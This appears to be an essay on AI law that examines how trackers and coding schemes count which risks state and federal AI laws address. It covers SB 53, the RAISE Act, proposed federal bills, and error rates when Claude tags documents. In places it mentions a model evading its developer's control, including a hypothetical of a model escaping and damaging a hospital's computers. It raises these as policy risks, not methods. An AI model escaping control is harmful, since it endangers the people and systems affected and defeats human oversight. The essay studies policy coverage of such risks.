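The AGORA codebook shows the problem with general tags. Arnold and colleagues illustrate the tag for harm to physical health or safety with a rule on a medical device that detects lesions in the gut, and SB 53 would earn the same tag. The device rule requires clinical tests to show that the device works as intended and to evaluate all "adverse events".

| | Device rule | SB 53 |
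|---|---|---|
| Danger | A device misses a lesion or injures a patient | A model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime or evades control |
| Scale | Any injury | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Main duty | Show that the device works | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| AGORA harm tag | Harm to health or safety | Harm to health or safety |

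Most obviously, this tag doesn't record the scale of the harm. If a legislature repealed two laws on mass-casualty weapons and passed two on diagnostic devices, the number of laws with the tag would stay the same. The tag also doesn't record whether the harm depends on someone misusing the system. A device maker can find most faults by testing the device as doctors will use it, while a developer worried about weapons has to imagine what a determined attacker might try.

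The tag also doesn't show how strict a law is. The device rule is arguably stricter than SB 53, even though SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, because the device maker has to demonstrate a result. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess the risks and describe what it does about them, but not to achieve any particular result.

A second field for severity, like the five levels in MIT's AI Incident Tracker, would solve part of this. For SB 53 and the RAISE Act, coders could copy the number of casualties from the text. For the EU AI Act, which gives no number, they would have to judge severity themselves.

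### Two laws among many state laws

Laws on catastrophic risk are rare among state AI laws, though how rare depends on which laws a count includes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) tracked 27 AI laws that 14 states enacted between 2023 and 2025. It selected laws with direct or indirect implications for private companies that develop or use AI, which would probably exclude laws on governments' own use of AI, such as California's SB 896.

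SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law in 2025, meet the forum's description. If they are among the 27, they make up about 7% of the list. That leaves at most 25 laws on everything else, from chatbots and deepfakes to hiring and health care, and the total doesn't show how many address each subject.

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and bills, which focus on bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. ZwillGen (2025) mentions bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions as well as frontier models. These are law firms' impressions, not counts, but they fit the ranking for California's 2024 laws, in which privacy was among the leading risk factors and security was not.

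By Hayden's count, states enacted 136 AI laws in 2025, 26 of which directly regulated AI companies. The two laws that address catastrophic risk are about 1.5% of the full set and about 8% of the smaller one. Both denominators are reasonable, but the second makes the share about five times as high.

The denominators are also hard to reconcile. Hayden's 26 laws come from a single year, while the forum's 27 span three years, even though its description includes laws with only indirect implications for companies. The forum calls its list a record of "key" laws, which suggests that its staff also selected laws by importance. A difference between two trackers' totals is therefore weak evidence that states have changed what they are doing.

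Counting laws equally also understates the importance of the California and New York laws, which cover the companies that build the most capable models. Those companies sell to customers everywhere, while a state law on AI in therapy may affect only a few businesses in that state. But the two laws are so similar that counting them separately overstates how much protection the second adds.

### Federal trackers and three new proposals

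Federal totals vary even more. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which targets intimate images, including deepfakes, published without consent. But the Emerging Technology Observatory counted 37 sections on AI in the defence act of December 2025 alone. Steptoe selects topics of interest, such as consumer protection, employment and restrictions on developers, and states that its tracker doesn't cover all AI legislation. Both counts are correct, but only Steptoe's comes close to what a company would call AI regulation.

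Other trackers sort bills by what their sponsors want to achieve. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, which uses information from Congress.gov, divides federal bills into five such categories. Its "Mitigating Harms" category includes bills on children's chatbots, copyright notices for training data and reports on layoffs. It also includes the AI for Secure Networks Act, which would only order a study of telecommunications security.

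Sorting bills by intent can miss provisions that address harms. The American Leadership in AI Act would set up a centre to define measures of AI safety and standardize adversarial testing, and would let victims of deepfakes claim up to $250,000 in damages. But the tracker files it under workforce development and research, so a count of bills that mitigate harms would leave it out. AGORA avoids this problem by using multiple tags.

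In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* found that Congress had enacted no law giving an agency broad powers to regulate AI. Members of Congress have since put forward three proposals that would give an agency such powers over the most capable models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described them in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None was law as of December 4, 2026.

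| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

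All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would largely remain in place. Both laws let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that state officials have designated as at least equally strict. A federal reporting scheme could therefore replace some state reporting without removing the states' other requirements.

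AGORA's other groups of codes might separate these proposals from SB 53 better than its harm codes would, but even those can put very different rules under one code. For example, one of its codes for incentives covers "access to business opportunities", including the right to do business at all. That code could apply to a requirement for approval before release, New York's rule that a developer must file its name and address before it operates a frontier model, and a preference for certified firms in public contracts.

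The three proposals came too late for Hung and colleagues' count of 684 federal documents, which stops in January 2026. If all three were added and scored 3 for dangerous capabilities, the number with good coverage would rise from 40 of 684 (5.8%) to 43 of 687 (6.3%). The rise might be smaller because AGORA's screeners might not accept a discussion draft. If Congress then passed one of the bills, the federal government would have its first law written to let it block a dangerous model, but the count would not change because it would already include the bill.

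## Why the counts disagree

Alignment and control scores highest of Franklin's eight risk domains. Yet AI pursuing its own goals only ties for 17th of 24 risks in Hung and colleagues' count of federal documents, and AGORA's tags can't be used to rank it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers read different documents, looked for different risks and set different standards for what counts as addressing a risk.

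| | Emerging Technology Observatory | Hung and colleagues | Zeng, Klyman and colleagues | Franklin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 147 documents from laws Congress enacted | 684 US federal documents, including bills | 8 government documents, 16 company policies | 21 prominent instruments |
| Dates | January 2020 to March 2025 | January 2020 to January 2026 | Policies available by mid-2024 | Published April 2026 |
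| Taxonomy | AGORA's 77 codes | MIT's 24 risks | 314 risks taken from the documents | 29 risks in 8 domains |
| Unit coded | Mostly segments, totalled by document | Whole document | Lines of text, totalled by government or company | Whole instrument |
| Threshold for "addressed" | Operative text that governs the risk | Any mention for breadth, detailed measures for depth | Any explicit reference, including in recitals | 1 for a mention, 2 for provisions, 3 for enforcement |
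| Coder | Two people per document | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People, without language models | Apparently Franklin alone |
| Where catastrophic risk ranks | No tag to rank | By mentions: dangerous capabilities 9th, weapons 10th, own goals joint 17th, multi-agent risks 23rd | Weapons and cyberattacks not among the risks all three governments share | Alignment 1st, security 3rd, long-term risk 4th |

(Weapons would rank 7th in the federal count if its figures and those for fraud are the wrong way round.)

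The threshold for counting a risk as covered can by itself change how risks rank, as it does for privacy and weapons in the federal documents. The two are far apart when counted by mentions but not when counted by good coverage. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues gave company policies half credit for naming a category without elaborating on it.

### Lists with no place for catastrophe

A tag count can show that laws neglect catastrophe, or that they cover it well, only if the list has a tag for it. AGORA's list has none, so its ranking for Congress supports neither claim.

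Newer schemes have the same problem. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores policies on ethical, technical and societal risks. Its technical group combines safety, security, robustness, reliability and how well AI works with older systems. A country with thorough rules on faulty medical software and none on AI-designed pathogens could get a high technical score.

Other lists would put a rule on AI-designed pathogens under a different heading. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores policies on five goals, and the rule could fall under "safety & security", "national security" or both. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) uses a Japanese government list that puts biological weapons under "addressing societal risks", along with critical infrastructure and autonomous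 agents. The three schemes' totals for "safety" or "societal risk" therefore measure different things.

Allowing only one label per bill also distorts the totals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) charts state AI bills in 19 categories whose shares add up to about 98%, so each bill apparently gets one label. Privacy accounts for 1.7% of the bills and frontier or foundation models for 2.9%, though state legislators probably don't worry more about frontier models than about privacy. A hiring bill with privacy rules would presumably be counted under employment, which accounts for 9.6%. By contrast, 27% of the federal documents mention privacy, because Claude could mark every risk it found in each one.

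### Which documents researchers collect

Defence acts make up 76% of the documents in the Observatory's count for Congress, which largely explains why security ranks first. Franklin chose instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which raised the score for alignment.

The size of the corpus matters too. Franklin's three company policies make up 14% of the 21 instruments and greatly affect the average. If Hung and colleagues added the same three to their federal documents, and Claude found misalignment in all of them, the share that mention it would rise only from 5.6% (38 of 684) to 6.0% (41 of 687).

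Counting a different set of government documents can rank everyday harms highest. *Regulating AI* (2026) examines what US state committees on AI have written about its benefits and risks. The committees raised data privacy, misuse, leaks, overreliance and job losses. They discussed benefits in much more depth than risks, and many of the benefits concerned public services, such as chatbots that answer residents' questions. A committee planning a chatbot for its own agencies has much more reason to think about leaked data than about pathogens.

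Researchers also have to decide which laws count as AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 AI laws that states enacted by July 1 and lists 28 laws on data centres separately. If all 137 counted as AI laws, a fifth of them would concern data centres. Environmental harm would then look like a major subject of state AI law if many of the data centre laws limit electricity or water use, but not if most of them offer tax breaks.

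### Bills and laws

Very few federal AI bills pass. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, scanned the official status records of 82,967 bills from the 114th to the 119th Congress (January 2015 onward). Of the 558 bills with AI titles, 14 (2.5%) became law, although the 119th Congress doesn't end until January 2027 and could still pass a few more. States passed about 12% of their AI bills in 2025, by Hayden's figures.

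A count that includes bills therefore mostly measures what legislators proposed. Sponsors can introduce a bill to draw attention to a problem without expecting it to pass, and its wording doesn't reveal much about its chances. Le and colleagues tested how well wording predicts passage, using 99 bills from several jurisdictions whose outcomes were known. A language model given only the text scored 0.80 at predicting which bills passed, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal one scored 0.86.

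The scan also misses much of what Congress has enacted on AI, because it searched titles and the defence acts' titles don't mention AI. This explains how Congress could pass only 14 bills with AI in their titles in more than a decade, while the Observatory found 147 AI documents in about five years of enacted law.

This matters because state evidence suggests that bills and laws deal with risks in different proportions. Automated decisions and employment, where many rules on discrimination belong, together made up 21% of the bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's chart, while chatbots made up 3.8%. Yet the Forum lists chatbots, health care and protections for innovation among the subjects on which legislatures most often passed bills. Chatbots have since become more prominent. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, counts close to 100 chatbot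 bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law.

There may be a similar difference within the federal counts. Congress regularly enacts provisions on military AI security in its defence acts, while the strongest proposals on dangerous models are still bills. Coverage of dangerous capabilities could therefore depend more on unpassed bills than coverage of security does. The MIT AI Risk Repository has an online chart that breaks down good coverage of each risk by legislative status, so its researchers could check this for the 684 federal documents.

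### How much each document counts

Hung and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow document counts as much in their totals as a major executive action. For example, one enacted document they mention creates a fellowship for research on water and floods at the National Weather Service, and lists AI among the possible research priorities.

If the archive included state law, SB 53 would also add one to the count. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats SB 53 as an early step towards an emergency response system because the law has rules on urgent incident reports. The fellowship and SB 53 would then count equally, although they clearly don't protect people equally well.

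Weighting the documents would help, but someone has to choose the weights. Suppose a corpus contains one binding law that covers catastrophic risk from frontier models and three training programmes that cover privacy. Privacy leads three to one in a simple count. If each programme has a weight of 1, catastrophic risk leads once the law's weight exceeds 3.

The documents don't contain a value for $w$. Weighting by the largest possible fine would give the training programmes no weight, while weighting by public spending might give the frontier law almost none. Carvão and colleagues argue that every method of policy analysis involves value judgments, and that researchers should state their choices so that others can challenge them. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it is hard to defend when the documents differ this much.

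### Older laws outside the corpus

AGORA's exclusion of general laws affects some risks much more than others. Employers who discriminate through software can break decades-old civil rights law. Food and drug law covers many medical devices that use AI, and US statutes protect particular kinds of personal data, such as medical and credit records. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues included the EU's broader privacy law, the GDPR, in their corpus, but AGORA's rule would exclude it.

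Older laws also address mass-casualty misuse. Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon has been a federal crime since 1990, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has covered hacking since 1986. Neither law has to mention AI to apply to an attacker who used a chatbot. As with discrimination, a low count of AI laws on weapons could partly mean that legislators think existing laws already cover the main offences.

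However, these laws mainly punish the attacker, and someone willing to kill thousands of people may not be deterred by a prison sentence. The biological weapons offence requires someone to act knowingly, so it would be hard to use against a developer who did not know its model had helped an attacker. Neither law requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Civil rights law is better targeted because it applies to employers, who can change their software and pay damages.

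The general law that comes closest to addressing loss of control is probably tort law, which the Emerging Technology Observatory excludes. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue, and that threat gives developers some reason to be careful. Safety rules for aircraft and medical devices also require manufacturers to show that automated systems behave as intended.

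But a lawsuit normally comes after the damage, and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Product rules apply to particular products, so they would probably not cover a general-purpose model that its developer uses only internally. SB 53's rules on internal use do cover that case.

On balance, leaving out older laws most understates protection against discrimination, privacy violations and unsafe products. It understates protection against weapons and hacking somewhat less, and protection against loss of control least. Adding the older laws would probably make loss of control look more neglected compared with other risks.

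### Small errors and rare risks

Even a fairly accurate coder can badly miscount the documents that address a rare risk. Suppose 3% of the 684 documents (about 21) truly address some risk, and a coder finds 90% of them but wrongly tags 3% of the rest. The table compares this with a risk that 27% of documents address, using the same error rates.

| | Rare risk (3%) | Common risk (27%) |
|---|---|---|
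| Documents that truly address it | 21 | 185 |
| Correctly tagged | 18 | 166 |
| Wrongly tagged | 20 | 15 |
| Total tagged | 38 | 181 |
| Share of tags that are right | 48% | 92% |

The count for the common risk is almost exactly right, although some of its tags are on the wrong documents. The count for the rare risk is nearly double the true number, and about half of its tags are wrong. As a result, the common risk appears less than five times as common as the rare one, when it is actually nine times as common.

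The calculation also works in reverse. If $p$ is the true share of documents that address a risk, $s$ the share of those that the coder finds and $f$ the share of the others that the coder wrongly tags, then the tagged share $q$ is

$$q = ps + (1-p)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Claude tagged 38 federal documents for AI pursuing its own goals, so $q$ is 5.6%. The real number depends heavily on $f$, the share of documents that don't address this risk but that Claude tags anyway. If Claude finds 90% of the true cases, the real number is about 35 when $f$ is 1%, 20 when it is 3%, and only four or five when it is 5%. The count could also be too low. If Claude finds only 60% of the true cases and $f$ is 1%, about 53 documents address the risk.

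Nobody has published these error rates for each risk, but the counts limit how high some of them can be. Claude tagged only nine documents for multi-agent risks and none for AI welfare. If it had wrongly tagged 3% of documents for either risk, that risk would have about 20 tags. Its rate of false tags must therefore differ from risk to risk, and is probably higher for risks whose definitions resemble ordinary policy language. Misalignment, which MIT defines broadly, could be one of them.

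### Changing the model

Hung and colleagues' counts also depend on the choice of Claude as coder. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani of the Japan AI Safety Institute tested how much such a choice can matter. They had five language models compare the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other documents, including Biden's executive order and the Trump administration's 2025 action plan. The models scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5 on 15 safety activities, such as evaluation and data quality. All five models received the same instructions, but their scores differed substantially, especially on rules for labelling AI-generated content.

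Three AI safety researchers then scored two of the pairs. Their scores were mostly close to one another, while the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. The researchers may have agreed somewhat more than they otherwise would have, because all three worked from the same machine-written summaries. The test also probably understates how much models can disagree. ChatGPT had already picked out the relevant activities from each document, so the five models never had to decide what a document addressed, which is the main decision in tagging.

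None of the five was a leading commercial model, and stronger models' results might differ less. But Carvão and colleagues report that commercial models' assessments of AI legislation also vary with the model and the prompt. Using better models won't settle what counts as a mention either, because careful people disagree about that.

Random errors would mostly add noise to the results, but models tend to make systematic ones. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that a researcher who picks a model to label data is implicitly picking "a particular error profile", which can change any result calculated from the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes how the labels can exaggerate or understate a real difference, or reverse its direction.

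Tagging errors could reverse a comparison between enacted AI laws and bills. Suppose 10% of laws and 8% of bills address weapons. A model finds all of them, but also wrongly tags 5% of the other bills because their findings contain alarming language. Then 12.6% of bills would appear to address weapons, compared with 10% of laws.

Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models' answers, for example by majority vote. This would reduce errors that only one model makes, but it wouldn't help if most models made the same mistake, such as reading any mention of "risk management" as coverage of governance failure.

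### Three readings of the counts

The best evidence for the view that AI law neglects catastrophic risk is the results on loss of control. Federal documents seldom cover AI pursuing its own goals or multi-agent risks in detail, and older laws protect less against these risks than against others. Weapons and cyberattacks were also not among the risks common to EU, US and Chinese documents in 2024, and few state bills in 2025 concerned frontier or foundation models. Franklin's high score for alignment doesn't refute this view, because voluntary company policies contribute a lot to that score.

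The evidence of neglect is much weaker for weapons and dangerous capabilities. Federal documents give good coverage to weapons and cyberattacks at least as often as to privacy, and California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk. Engine describes an Illinois bill that would go further than either state's laws by requiring outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that law neglects loss of control than the broader claim that it neglects catastrophe.

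Others think the law neglects people whom AI already harms, and they can cite the gaps on jobs, inequality and the environment. Franklin's average scores are lowest for economic risks and risks to people and society, and hardly any federal documents have good coverage of inequality, environmental harm or the devaluation of human work. Discrimination also appears much less often in federal documents than in the research literature.

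The claim that the law neglects present harms is weaker for discrimination than it looks, because civil rights law already applies to much of it. Labour and environmental laws also exist, but they mostly don't address the loss of whole occupations to AI. States have addressed some present harms, with at least a dozen new chatbot laws in 2026 alone. The claim is strongest for economic harms and federal documents. It is compatible with the view that the law neglects loss of control, and the federal counts suggest that Congress and federal agencies have written little about either.

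The sceptical view is that the counts can't show which risks the law addresses. Even perfectly accurate tags would show what documents discuss, not how well people are protected. New York, for example, weakened its RAISE Act in a way that scores would probably miss. The federal counts also mix bills with laws, rely on one model and leave out older statutes. These objections rule out a confident ranking of weapons, privacy and discrimination, because their counts are fairly close and the older laws on them differ so much.

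They are less convincing for the risks at the bottom of the list. Multi-agent risks came near the bottom on both versions of MIT's scale, and Claude tends to apply too many tags, so the true counts for rare risks are more likely to be below its counts than above them. The misalignment count is less certain because relevant provisions may not name it. But even if Claude had missed half of the documents that address misalignment and made no false tags, the true number would be 76 of 684, or 11%, still well below the 27% that mention privacy.
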